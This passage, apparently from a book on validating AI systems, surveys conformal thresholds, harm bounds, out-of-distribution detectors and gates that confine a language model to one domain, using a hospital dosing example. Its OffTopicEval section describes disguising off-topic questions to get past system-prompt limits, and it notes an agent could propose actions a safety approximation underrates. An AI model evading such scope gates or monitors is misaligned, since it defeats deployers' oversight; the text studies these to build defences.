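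Suppose a system abstains and asks a person unless its set contains exactly one option. In 12% of the questions where the combined predictor switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the set contained only the wrong answer, so the system would have given it without asking anyone. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, the figure was 71%.

Reweighting the questions doesn't help, because they are the same in calibration and in use, so every weight is 1. The hospital could treat the other agents' messages as part of the question, but it would need to know how often each kind of conversation will occur, and the messages can change at any time. When Hu and Su calibrated on examples that included the wrong answers, coverage returned to 90%, but only because the sets grew. The system then answered 3.6% of questions without asking a person, compared with 44.6% when the models worked alone.

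### The same model with different settings

A model's probabilities also depend on how the software runs it. One setting is the temperature T, which divides the scores before the software converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a model gives two doses scores of 2 and 0, and the second dose is correct. The second dose's probability is 0.27 at temperature T = 2, 0.12 at T = 1 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. A rule that keeps every dose with a probability of at least 0.15 includes the correct one only at T = 2. The highest-scoring dose is the same at all three temperatures, so accuracy would not change.

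Another setting is quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models with 12 combinations of temperature and quantization. They ran the models in a four-bit format at T = 0.5 and compared thresholds calibrated with the same settings and with the other 11 combinations. The target was 90%, and the figures are averages over the eight models:

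| Questions | Same settings | Different settings, average | Different settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| Sorting encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth task, choosing actions on a phone, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. Some mismatches raised coverage above the target, and nobody can yet predict which ones will do harm. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that changing either setting is enough to cause problems. Their averages are better evidence for temperature than for quantization, because 9 of the 11 mismatched combinations in the table involved a change in temperature.

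One remedy is to calibrate a threshold for every combination of settings and use the most permissive one. This guarantees the target coverage for each combination if the new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions. In the tests, it restored coverage in nearly every case. However, it produces larger prediction sets, and the hospital has to know the possible settings in advance. The settings also belong in the provenance record, because an entry that lists only "Model 4, prompt 7" would not show that someone had changed the temperature.

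### Moving a threshold to a new dataset

Kotte calibrated thresholds on data from one source and tested them on data from another. For example, a threshold for finding names was calibrated on news articles and tested on social media posts or Wikipedia, and one for answering questions was calibrated on trivia and tested on questions from Google searches. There were 16 tests across several models, each with a target loss of 10%. Fixed thresholds missed the target in 14 of them, and in the other two the system answered almost nothing. The models' average losses on the new datasets were between 40% and 84%. According to the formula for the minimum abstention rate, meeting the target would have required declining at least 33–82% of cases, depending on the test.

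Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the threshold as results come in. Let λ be the confidence that the assistant needs before it answers. A version of the rule for abstention is

new λ = old λ + γ(loss − α)

where α is the target and γ sets the size of each step. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. With α = 0.10, γ = 0.01 and λ = 0.80, a wrong answer raises the threshold to 0.809, while a right answer or an abstention lowers it to 0.799. One error therefore cancels out nine questions without an error, which keeps the threshold steady when 10% of questions end in a wrong answer.

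This rule works best when conditions change slowly. If the share of wrong answers rises to 20%, the threshold increases by an average of 0.001 per question, so raising it by 0.10 takes about 100 questions. After a sudden change, the assistant therefore makes many mistakes before the threshold is high enough. The rule also needs the true answers soon after each decision. If pharmacists check the doses a month later, the threshold reflects last month's patients.

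If the threshold stays strictly between 0 and 1, the average loss after n questions is within 1/(γn) of the target. With γ = 0.01, the gap is at most 10 percentage points after 1,000 questions and 1 point after 10,000. This average counts abstentions as questions without an error, so if the assistant answers only 40% of questions, a 10% loss over all questions means that 25% of its answers are wrong.

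Kotte reports that adaptive thresholds helped when change was gradual. When the data stayed in their original order, so that topics drifted over time, fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 tests and adaptive thresholds missed it in 1. But adaptive thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 moves between datasets at each of seven step sizes.

Both results need repeating, because the rule printed in Kotte's paper appears to have the wrong sign. The rule adds γ(α − loss), so a wrong answer lowers the confidence required for the next one. The same sign is correct in the original method, which adjusts the permitted error rate instead of a confidence threshold. If Kotte's software used the printed rule, that could explain why the adaptive system answered at least 90% of cases in 8 of the 16 tests, with losses of 43–73% on those answers.

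Kotte also tested a monitor that receives the right answer to every question, including those the system declines. It allows an answer only when an upper limit on the loss at the current threshold is below the target. It certified no threshold in any of the 16 tests, so it missed no targets but gave no answers. On an easier task, extracting fields from documents, it answered 65% of cases and made no errors.

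A short proof shows why such a monitor also needs results for the questions the system declines. If a system learns only whether the answers it gives are correct, it has no evidence about new conditions until it answers a question under them, and that first answer may be wrong. Without further assumptions, a system that must keep its error rate below the target at every moment can therefore never answer. The need for results on declined questions is easier for a hospital to meet, because a pharmacist has to work out the dose whenever the assistant declines.

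### Certified abstention for known conditions

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) takes a more cautious approach, with separate thresholds for conditions that its developers have already seen. It is designed for language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the departments that could handle a customer's message. A small statistical model predicts errors from signals such as the number of options and their probabilities. Software then certifies a threshold on held-out calibration examples, using the same strictest-first search as Kotte. For each known set of conditions, this gives at least a 90% chance that the error rate among answers meets the target, if new questions are exchangeable with the calibration examples. Unfamiliar questions get the stricter of two thresholds, but the guarantee does not cover them.

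Saeed and colleagues tested two models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, in nine changed settings. Three training runs made 27 tests per model, though the runs shared the same questions. With a target of 10%, the results were:

| Method | Small model: tests above target | Small model: answer rate | Larger model: tests above target | Larger model: answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4 | 33% | 6 | 60% |
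| Certified threshold on the highest probability | 15 | 43% | 5 | 56% |
| Conformal sets with one option | 14 | 54% | 9 | 74% |
| Stricter threshold for every question | 3 | 33% | 2 | 53% |

The results did not violate the conformal sets' guarantee, which applies only to coverage. The last method looks best, but the researchers found it only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. The full system never exceeded the 5% target, but it answered 0% of the changed questions with the small model and 1.4% with the larger one.

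No threshold would have worked in some settings. On the two hardest sets, even the small model's most confident 5% of choices were wrong 30–60% of the time. When the researchers removed the correct option from the list, the system abstained on only about 40% of questions. Changes in how often each answer was correct were easier to detect. The software detected 95–99% of them by comparing the model's last 50 choices with their usual frequencies.

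Another approach is to use a score that is less sensitive to the change. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, add up how much the question reduces uncertainty about an answer in each layer of the network, and combine the total with how often the model repeats the answer. They report a better balance between errors and set size, especially when the calibration and test questions come from different academic subjects, but they don't claim that this restores the guarantee.

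### Bounding the chance of harm

A different kind of guarantee starts from several theories of how the world works. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating an action's chance of causing harm under each theory and blocking the action if that chance is too high under any plausible theory. A theory's posterior probability is its starting, or prior, probability multiplied by the probability it gave to the observed data, rescaled so that the posteriors of all the theories add up to 1.

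Suppose the hospital considers three theories about the six-year-old's dose:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that 100 mg causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Children need the same dose per kilogram as adults | 0.90 | 1% |
| Children clear the drug more slowly | 0.08 | 30% |
| Children clear the drug much more slowly | 0.02 | 80% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by these probabilities, is 4.9%. If the hospital's limit is 10%, a system that uses the average would approve the dose. But if children do clear the drug more slowly, the real risk is 30%.

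The proposed rule instead ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if that theory's probability is at least a fraction r of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With r = 0.05, the rule keeps the second theory, because 0.08 is more than 0.05 × 0.98, and drops the third, because 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1. The highest chance of harm among the remaining theories is 30%, so the system blocks the dose.

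The true theory may lose support by chance, but with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior never falls below δ times its prior. If r is smaller than that product, then with the same probability the true theory stays on the list and the highest estimate on the list is at least as high as the real risk. This holds without exchangeability, even when the observations depend on one another or conditions change over time.

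The guarantee requires the true theory to have enough prior probability. For 90% confidence with r = 0.05, that prior must be above 0.05/0.1, or 50%. With r = 0.01, it only needs to be above 10%, but the third theory then stays on the list and the bound rises to 80%. The more theories a system considers, the smaller their priors have to be, and the more cautious the rule becomes.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simple game with ten actions, where too large a reward caused an explosion. The software started with 1,024 equally likely settings of the game, so 90% confidence required r to be below about 1 in 10,000. The rule blocked almost every action when r was very small, but few when r was large, and explosions were then common. At values in between, it performed about as well as a rule based on the average risk.

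The researchers themselves raise the main objections. Calculating posterior probabilities for realistic theories and searching for the most worrying plausible theory both take too much computation, so software would have to approximate them. An AI agent might then learn to propose actions whose risk the approximation underestimates. A simple theory that wrongly predicts harm may also remain plausible no matter how much data the system collects, and so block useful actions.

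Misspecification is a deeper problem, because the proof of the bound no longer applies if no theory on the list is true. With independent data, the posterior then favours the theories that best predict the observations, but these may be wrong about harm. For example, if the hospital's records contain only adults, theories that differ only about children predict those records equally well, so the priors alone determine their relative probabilities.

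Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) openly accept this limit in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They propose training a model to approximate the posterior probabilities and adding a guardrail that withholds an answer when the predicted risk of giving it is too high. They prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that becomes dangerous by underestimating harm in a coordinated way. But they measure safety against the posterior, not the truth, and exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. A system whose data gave it good reason to treat children as small adults could meet that standard and still give the six-year-old the wrong dose.

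## Can a system recognise inputs outside its validated domain?

Some limits of a validated domain are easy to check. If the nurse gives the patient's age, a rule such as `ageYears ≥ 18` catches the six-year-old. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch inputs that no written rule covers.

A detector computes a score for each input and accepts the input if the score reaches a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold using only familiar inputs, which come from the same source as the training data. For example, they may set it so that the detector accepts 95% of these inputs. They then test the detector on foreign inputs, which come from another source, and count how many it accepts. They also report an AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank familiar inputs above foreign ones. Most experiments use image classifiers, networks that pick one label from a fixed list, because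 pictures that fit none of the labels are easy to find.

### Unusual, foreign or wrong

An input can be unusual, come from another source, or lead the model to a wrong answer, and people often treat these as the same thing. Three hypothetical patients show the difference:

| Patient | Unusual? | From another source? | Wrong dose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult who weighs 190 kg and needs the usual 5 mg per kilogram | Yes | No | No |
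| A 17-year-old on the children's ward who has typical adult measurements and needs the adult dose | No | Yes | No |
| A 70 kg adult whose file fails to mention kidney disease | No | No | Yes |

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show that the last two questions can have very different answers. Their network labelled 93.7% of a set of small photographs correctly. When they doubled the brightness, it still got 80.4% right, and at four times the brightness, 37.9%. There is no obvious brightness at which the pictures become out-of-distribution. A detector that rejected every picture with doubled brightness would discard about four correct labels for each wrong one.

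The team also simulated a perfect detector by using the true source of every picture. In 18 of their tests, the network had no correct label for the foreign pictures. The perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of those tests, because the network also mislabels familiar pictures. When the foreign pictures were altered versions of familiar ones, the detector missed more errors and rejected many correct labels.

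### Four kinds of detector

The simplest detector rejects an input when the network's highest class probability, max pᵢ, is low. But this probability depends only on the gaps between the network's scores. If a network with two labels gives them scores of 8 and 4 for one picture, and 4 and 0 for another, the highest probability is 0.982 both times.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use a quantity that also depends on how high the scores are:

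E(x) = −T ln Σᵢ exp(zᵢ/T)

With the temperature T set to 1, the energies of the two pictures are −8.02 and −4.02. Training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs, so the detector rejects inputs with high energy. In a real case, the highest probability was 1.0 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for a foreign picture of a house number, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of foreign pictures, using energy cut the average share wrongly accepted from 51% to 33%. The improvement was much smaller when averaged over all thresholds, with the average AUROC rising from 0.909 to 0.919.

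Another detector measures distance between activations. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

D(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here h is the input's activation vector, μ_c is the average activation for class c, and the matrix Σ describes how activations normally vary. Suppose activations consist of two independent numbers with standard deviations of 1 and 3. A difference of 3 from the average in the first number gives a squared distance of 3²/1² = 9. The same difference in the second number gives 3²/3² = 1, because that number often varies this much.

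The fourth approach trains a generative model to estimate the likelihood p(x) of an input, and rejects unlikely inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found a serious flaw in this approach, which is that a model can assign higher likelihood to inputs unlike its training data. They trained a model on photographs of animals and vehicles and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a more likely picture. New photographs from the same source averaged 3.464 bits, while pictures of house numbers, which were absent from the training data, averaged 2.389. Two other types of generative model also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles.

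The researchers attribute this partly to differences in how much each set of pictures varies. Suppose a hospital's adult patients weigh 75 kg on average but range widely, while everyone in an outside group weighs almost exactly 75 kg. A model based only on the patients' weights would assign everyone in the outside group a higher likelihood than a typical patient.

### When dogs look like cats

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such problems have no simple fix. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, but these may not separate those classes from everything else. The researchers trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network's activations for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC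 was 0.537, barely better than chance.

Li and colleagues estimated how well any detector based on activations could do. They took networks trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object and trained a simple classifier, the "oracle", on the networks' activations for both familiar and foreign pictures. Real detectors, which never see the foreign pictures in advance, did worse than the oracle. Even the oracle confused some pictures in the hardest foreign set. The researchers call this remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because the oracle can only draw a straight boundary and a more flexible classifier might do better.

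Much of the gap came from irrelevant directions in the activations. When the researchers used the foreign pictures to choose the most useful directions, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. However, the best directions for one foreign set made detection worse on others.

Detectors based on the network's confidence fail for a different reason. A photograph that contains several objects may have several correct labels, so the network's confidence in any one label is rightly low even though the photograph is familiar. Its confidence can also be high for foreign pictures. Across 14 networks, these detectors accepted more than 60% of foreign pictures on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

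Li and colleagues also tested the most popular remedies:

| Remedy | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Combine activations with confidence | No consistent improvement, and no help when the activations overlap |
| Train the network to be unsure about sample foreign pictures | Accuracy on altered familiar pictures fell by more than 10% |
| Use epistemic uncertainty, for example from an ensemble | It shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though foreign inputs still exist |
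| Add a class for "anything else" | It worked only for foreign pictures like those used in training |
| Use a larger network and more data | The largest network's oracle still had an error of over 5% on the hardest foreign set |
| Use a generative model | A better model of familiar data could be a worse detector |

One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines and to put anything else in an extra class, with cups and skyscrapers as training examples for that class. It then put bottles and cans in the extra class but often misclassified hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

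Judging whether an input is more likely to be foreign than familiar requires the ratio p(x | foreign) / p(x | familiar), and a generative model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood, even though 2 is about seven times as likely under the foreign distribution as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times as likely under the familiar one.

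Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should handle a change or flag it. A network that reads scans should usually handle scans from a different hospital. They consider an extra class the most natural way to flag foreign inputs, provided its training examples represent the foreign inputs the system will meet. The hospital could train such a class on questions about children, which it can anticipate, but not on inputs it can't anticipate. They also find that training on many classes generally helps, and they call for new methods that directly estimate the probability that an input is foreign.

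A system can also use separate thresholds for foreign inputs and for likely errors. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* using the F1 score, which is higher when a system accepts correct answers and rejects everything else. Adding a foreign-input detector to the highest class probability raised F1 from 57.0 to at most 59.2 when the foreign pictures, such as handwritten digits, were very different from the familiar ones, but only from 67.4 to 67.7 when they were more similar. These figures assume the best possible thresholds for the test pictures. In a more realistic test, the researchers chose both thresholds using one foreign set and applied them to another. This gave an F1 of 26.0, compared with 24.4 for a single confidence threshold and 31.9 for the best possible pair.

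### What no detector can learn

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when a method that sees only familiar examples can learn to detect foreign ones. They count a method as successful if, for every pair of familiar and foreign sources under consideration, its error approaches the lowest its class of models can achieve as it sees more examples. They prove that no method can do this for all possible pairs, partly because the same input may come from either source.

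A detector can fail even when the validated and foreign sources never overlap. Suppose a hospital's records include adults who weigh 60, 61 and 63 kg. At one possible hospital, some adults also weigh 62 kg. At another, everyone who weighs 62 kg belongs to a foreign group. The same records fit both hospitals, so no rule based on them alone can classify 62 kg correctly at both. More records make the gaps smaller, but without further assumptions, foreign inputs could always lie in the gaps that remain.

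Whether detection works therefore depends on both the sources of the inputs and the class of models. For a standard type of neural network, Fang and colleagues prove that detection works for all pairs of non-overlapping sources only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Their theory gives more reason to expect success with pictures whose content and style clearly differ from the familiar ones. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

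Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, get more positive results by relaxing the definition of success. They let the number of examples depend on the pair of sources, instead of requiring one number that is enough for all pairs:

| Assumption about the two sources | Can a method learn to detect foreign inputs? |
|---|---|
| They never overlap | No |
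| A gap of at least a known size separates them | Yes |
| They never overlap, and the probability density of at least one is smooth | Yes |
| They never overlap, and the familiar inputs fill a region without holes or dents | Not with two or more measurements per input |
| The same, and the familiar inputs also have a probability density | Yes |

If the familiar inputs also fit within a region of known size, a fixed number of examples is enough for the second and third rows.

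For the second row, if foreign inputs are always more than 2 kg away from familiar ones, the detector can safely accept anyone within 2 kg of a recorded adult. It accepts the 62 kg patient because a recorded adult weighs 63 kg. But many limits of a validated domain have no such gap between familiar and foreign inputs. A patient one day short of their 18th birthday is almost identical to one who turned 18 today, so the hospital has to write the age limit down as a rule.

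### Does a general model have an outside?

An image classifier has a known training set and a short list of labels, whereas a language model has trained on much of the web, and its developer may not disclose the text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes truly foreign data as hard to define for such models. To create a case where they knew what the training data lacked, the researchers trained a small model on AI-written children's stories with essentially no spelling mistakes, then added typos to the test stories.

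Another approach is to estimate how much a test overlaps with the training data. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that process pictures and text, reports with 95% confidence that the training data of at least 90% of open models overlapped with one of its picture sets by no more than 5%. Researchers can't inspect the training data of closed models in this way.

General models can still fail on unfamiliar material. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) warns that their performance can drop abruptly when the input is in a different language or uses highly specialised jargon. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that broad training makes many subjects less unfamiliar, but that a model may look robust only because a test resembles its training data, and may then fail when the goal, the form of interaction or a hidden assumption changes. People also adapt their questions to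 a model's answers, so the mix of inputs keeps changing. The book therefore recommends continuous monitoring rather than a single test.

The nurse's question about a child's dose is outside the validated domain because the hospital tested the assistant only on adults. The question may still closely resemble the general model's training data, which probably include many leaflets about children's doses. A detector for the hospital's domain would therefore have to compare new questions with the ones the hospital tested, not with the model's training data. Some gates around language-model services work this way. Even then, two questions that differ only in the patient's age may produce very similar activations.

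### Treating false statements as a detection problem

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, use the same kind of detector for a different purpose. They treat each token a language model writes as a choice among more than 100,000 labels, and measure how far the activation would have to move before another token scored higher. For the leading token a and an alternative b, the distance is

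(z_a − z_b) / ‖w_a − w_b‖

where z is a token's score and w is the vector of weights that the model uses to compute it. If the leading token's score is higher by 3 and the two weight vectors are 2 apart, the distance is 1.5. The method adjusts these distances for the position of the activation, then averages them over the likeliest alternatives and over the whole answer. A small average suggests that the answer is false.

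Many detectors need the average activation over the training data, which is impractical to compute for a language model. The researchers instead estimate it from the model's weights, as the point where the model favours no token over any other. These are the AUROC values for telling right answers from wrong ones with a three-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Questions | Distance score | Best existing method tested | Semantic entropy |
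|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge (CSQA) | 0.692 | 0.660 | 0.606 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.764 | 0.743 | 0.644 |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.762 | 0.729 | 0.647 |

With a Qwen model, the distance score beat the best existing method by 1 to 4.5 points. The researchers computed semantic entropy from only three samples per question, which weakens the comparison with that method. The distance score needs only one answer and increased the time per token by about 2%. Its advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long, as on TriviaQA.

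Despite its origin, this score measures the model's confidence, not where a question came from, so it can also give false reassurance when the model is highly confident in a wrong dose.

### Novelty, error and evidence

Guérin and colleagues think that detectors should aim to catch errors rather than foreign inputs. People often set the limits of the familiar domain without considering how well the model generalises, so a good detector of foreign inputs may reject many correct answers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) similarly objects that researchers say they want to catch wrong predictions but test how well their methods detect a change in the data. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), techniques designed to detect foreign inputs are also generally worse at catching errors.

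This argument is strong when somebody can check the answers. Guérin and colleagues point out that researchers can easily measure how many errors a detector catches, because their test images come with correct labels. The hospital has no such labels for cases outside the assistant's validated domain. The assistant may be excellent at children's doses, but neither good results on adults nor a high confidence score would show that. The score may reflect only how consistent the assistant's answers are.

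A validated domain therefore covers only the questions on which people have evidence that the model is reliable, and the model may also be reliable on others. An assistant that declines every question about children may withhold many correct answers. The hospital can find out how many by having pharmacists mark the assistant's answers to children's questions before any nurse relies on them. If they marked a random sample of 230 and found no errors, the hospital could be 90% confident that the error rate on such questions was below 1%. It could then extend the validated domain to children without changing the model.

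## Can a general model be confined to one domain?

A general model that answers questions about adult doses can also write poems and give tax advice, whether or not anybody at the hospital has tested it on them. The cheapest way to confine it is a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well this works. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, each with a role, a list of what to answer and what to decline, and some examples. They then gave 20 open-weight models in-scope questions and 3,351 unrelated exam questions. Finally, they had a language model disguise the unrelated questions as in-scope ones without changing what they asked. These are the English results for four of the models:

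| Model | In-scope questions answered | Unrelated questions declined | Disguised questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |

On average, the first three models answered 12% of the unrelated questions and 83% of the disguised ones. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 71%, but its table shows that this is the increase from the first figure to the second.) Mistral was best at declining disguised questions but also declined more than a quarter of legitimate ones. Reminding the models of their instructions helped, in the best case raising the refusal rate on out-of-scope questions by 41%.

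Developers can also train a model to stay in scope. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared several ways to do this. Ordinary fine-tuning, which taught the model to reply "I cannot answer that", worked best when the training examples included many kinds of out-of-scope request. When there were few kinds, a method called circuit breakers worked better. It trains the model so that its activations for out-of-scope requests point in a new direction, which disrupts the answer. In a test with mathematics and programming as the permitted tasks, the model declined 28% of unfamiliar kinds of out-of-scope request with a system prompt alone and 96% with circuit breakers. In both cases, it wrongly declined about 16% of permitted requests.

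Another option is to leave the model unchanged and put a gate around it. An input gate checks each request before the model writes anything, so the model uses no compute answering rejected requests. But it can't catch an unacceptable answer to an acceptable question. An output gate can, but only after the model has written the answer.

### Scoring a request before the model answers

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, built an input gate from the model's own activations. Their method has three steps:

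1. For every layer, software fits a linear score to the activation at the request's last token, using examples of in-scope and out-of-scope requests. It keeps the layer whose score best separates further examples of the two.
2. The conformal quantile rule sets the threshold from in-scope requests alone, so that the gate rejects about 5% of them. With M calibration requests, the guaranteed limit is 5% + 1/(M + 1), or 6% for 99 requests.
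3. As requests arrive, the software adds up evidence that the gate is rejecting more of them than it would if they were all in scope.

The evidence starts at 1 and changes with every request. If b is the baseline rejection rate and p₁ is a higher rate chosen in advance, a rejection multiplies the evidence by p₁/b and an acceptance multiplies it by (1 − p₁)/(1 − b). With b = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.5, these factors are 10 and about 0.53. Suppose the hospital wants a certificate once the evidence reaches 20:

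| Request | Gate's decision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept | 0.53 |
| 2 | Reject | 5.3 |
| 3 | Accept | 2.8 |
| 4 | Reject | 27.7 |

The fourth request takes the evidence past 20. If the gate rejects only 5% of requests, each request multiplies the evidence by an average of 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.53 ≈ 1, so the evidence doesn't tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, even if somebody checks after every request.

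The certificate applies to a stream of requests, not a single request. It could alert the hospital that the children's ward had started to use the assistant, but a single question about a six-year-old can multiply the evidence by at most 10. A small change in the stream may also never lead to a certificate. With p₁ = 0.5, the evidence grows in the long run only if the gate rejects more than about 22% of requests. Li and colleagues use p₁ = 0.3, which lowers this threshold to about 15%, and a level of 100.

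The limit on false certificates doesn't strictly hold for every gate, because the conformal guarantee holds only on average. A particular gate may reject 7% of in-scope requests instead of 5%. On a stream of new in-scope examples, the method issued false certificates about 2% of the time, compared with the intended 1%.

### How much the gate owes to its out-of-scope examples

The main comparison used Llama 2 and five pairs of datasets. On the hardest pair, two groups of closely related banking requests, the linear score had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.67 for the Mahalanobis distance at the model's final layer. When set to catch 95% of the out-of-scope requests, the linear gate also rejected 18% of the in-scope ones, while the distance gate rejected 83%.

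But the linear score had learned from out-of-scope examples, and the Mahalanobis distance uses only in-scope ones. In a second set of tests, Li and colleagues compared both scores at the same layer. "Rejected" is the share of the test requests that scored above the calibrated threshold:

| In-scope requests | Test requests | Linear: AUROC | Linear: rejected | Distance: AUROC | Distance: rejected |
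|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Sentences for translation | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Travel | Banking | 0.98 | 94% | 0.99 | 92% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs for a logic task | 0.75 | 40% | 0.84 | 0% |
| 38 kinds of banking request | 39 other kinds | 0.45 | 4% | 0.70 | 18% |
| 38 kinds of banking request | The same kinds, reworded | 0.60 | 13% | 1.00 | 100% |

On the closely related banking requests in the second test, the linear score did slightly worse than chance, at 0.45, and the distance score did better. The paper doesn't explain why the same kind of boundary gave 0.96 in the first test. One possible reason is that the score in the first test had learned from the same kinds of request it later had to reject. That may not be the whole reason, because the second test's out-of-scope examples reportedly came from the same banking dataset. Seeing such examples also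 isn't enough by itself, since a simpler score that used them to find a single direction reached only 0.70 in the first test.

The newsgroup test is a clearer case because the out-of-scope examples used in development were questions and the test requests were sentence pairs. The linear score transferred only partly to the sentence pairs. The distance score ranked them better but rejected none, because none scored higher than the most unusual 5% of newsgroup posts.

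The last row shows the opposite problem. A language model had reworded the banking requests without changing what customers wanted, and the distance gate rejected every one. A similar gate in a hospital might reject ordinary questions from nurses who phrased them unusually.

### Learning from in-scope examples alone

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) builds an input gate from in-scope text alone. The method uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features out of about 16,000. These features are much like those in attribution graphs. For each text, the software keeps the ten strongest features in every layer, excluding very common ones. It then learns which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next.

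For a new text, the score is the average of −ln p(j | i) over all pairs of a feature i in one layer and a feature j in the next. Suppose a feature for drug doses leads to one for body weight in 20% of its recorded transitions. The value for that pair is 1.6. A pair that never occurred in the in-scope texts might get a probability of 0.0001, which gives a value of 9.2. A high average means that many of the text's transitions were rare or absent in the in-scope texts.

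Shaheen and Mendelson compared this with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a text is under a copy of the model fine-tuned on the domain than under the original. These are the AUROC values for a Gemma model with two billion parameters:

| What the gate had to separate | Feature transitions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts from four other datasets | 0.92–0.99 | Over 0.99 |
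| One news topic from three others | 0.88–0.98 | 0.73–0.82 |
| 150 narrow kinds of request from everything else | 0.74 | 0.87 |

The method did well on news topics but not on the 150 narrow kinds of request. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the poor result on narrow requests to features too coarse to tell them apart. A nine-billion-parameter model did better on the narrow requests (0.84) but worse on news.

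Feature names can also make a gate's decisions easier to audit. A gate trained on business news accepted a report that the dataset files under science and technology. The report was about the computer maker Gateway's quarterly loss, and most readers would agree that it is about business. The software listed features for acquisitions and financial reporting. However, the software lists the pairs that raised the score most, so they are only indirect evidence of why the score was low enough for the gate to accept the report.

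The method in *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) also learns only from acceptable examples, but doesn't need access to the model. Three networks called text encoders turn about 40,000 safe prompts into vectors. The software then measures how closely a new prompt's vectors fit among these and flags any prompt that fits unusually badly. The researchers designed the method for safety refusals, but it can also restrict a model to one subject.

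When set to catch 95% of the offensive posts in one collection, the method wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 51.7% for the best existing tool. This comparison favors the method because the offensive posts came from social media and the safe prompts were mostly instructions to an assistant, so a harmless post might look just as untypical. On another collection, XSTest, catching 95% of harmful requests meant flagging at least 81% of safe prompts. When Ganguly and colleagues used a safe set that contained profanity, neither their method nor any other did much better than chance. The method was nearly perfect at keeping a system on mathematics and away from cooking or philosophy, but so were most older methods.

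The software can also check an answer while the model is still writing it. Checks every 20 tokens added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000.

### A limit on what the model can say

None of these gates limits what an attacker could get the model to write. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, provide such a limit with an output gate called VALID. It uses two language models. The main model L writes an answer y to the prompt x. A much smaller guide model G, trained only on text from the domain, then computes how likely it would be to write y itself. The guide never reads the prompt. If the answer has N tokens, the gate releases it only if

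log₂( L(y | x) / G(y) ) ≤ kN

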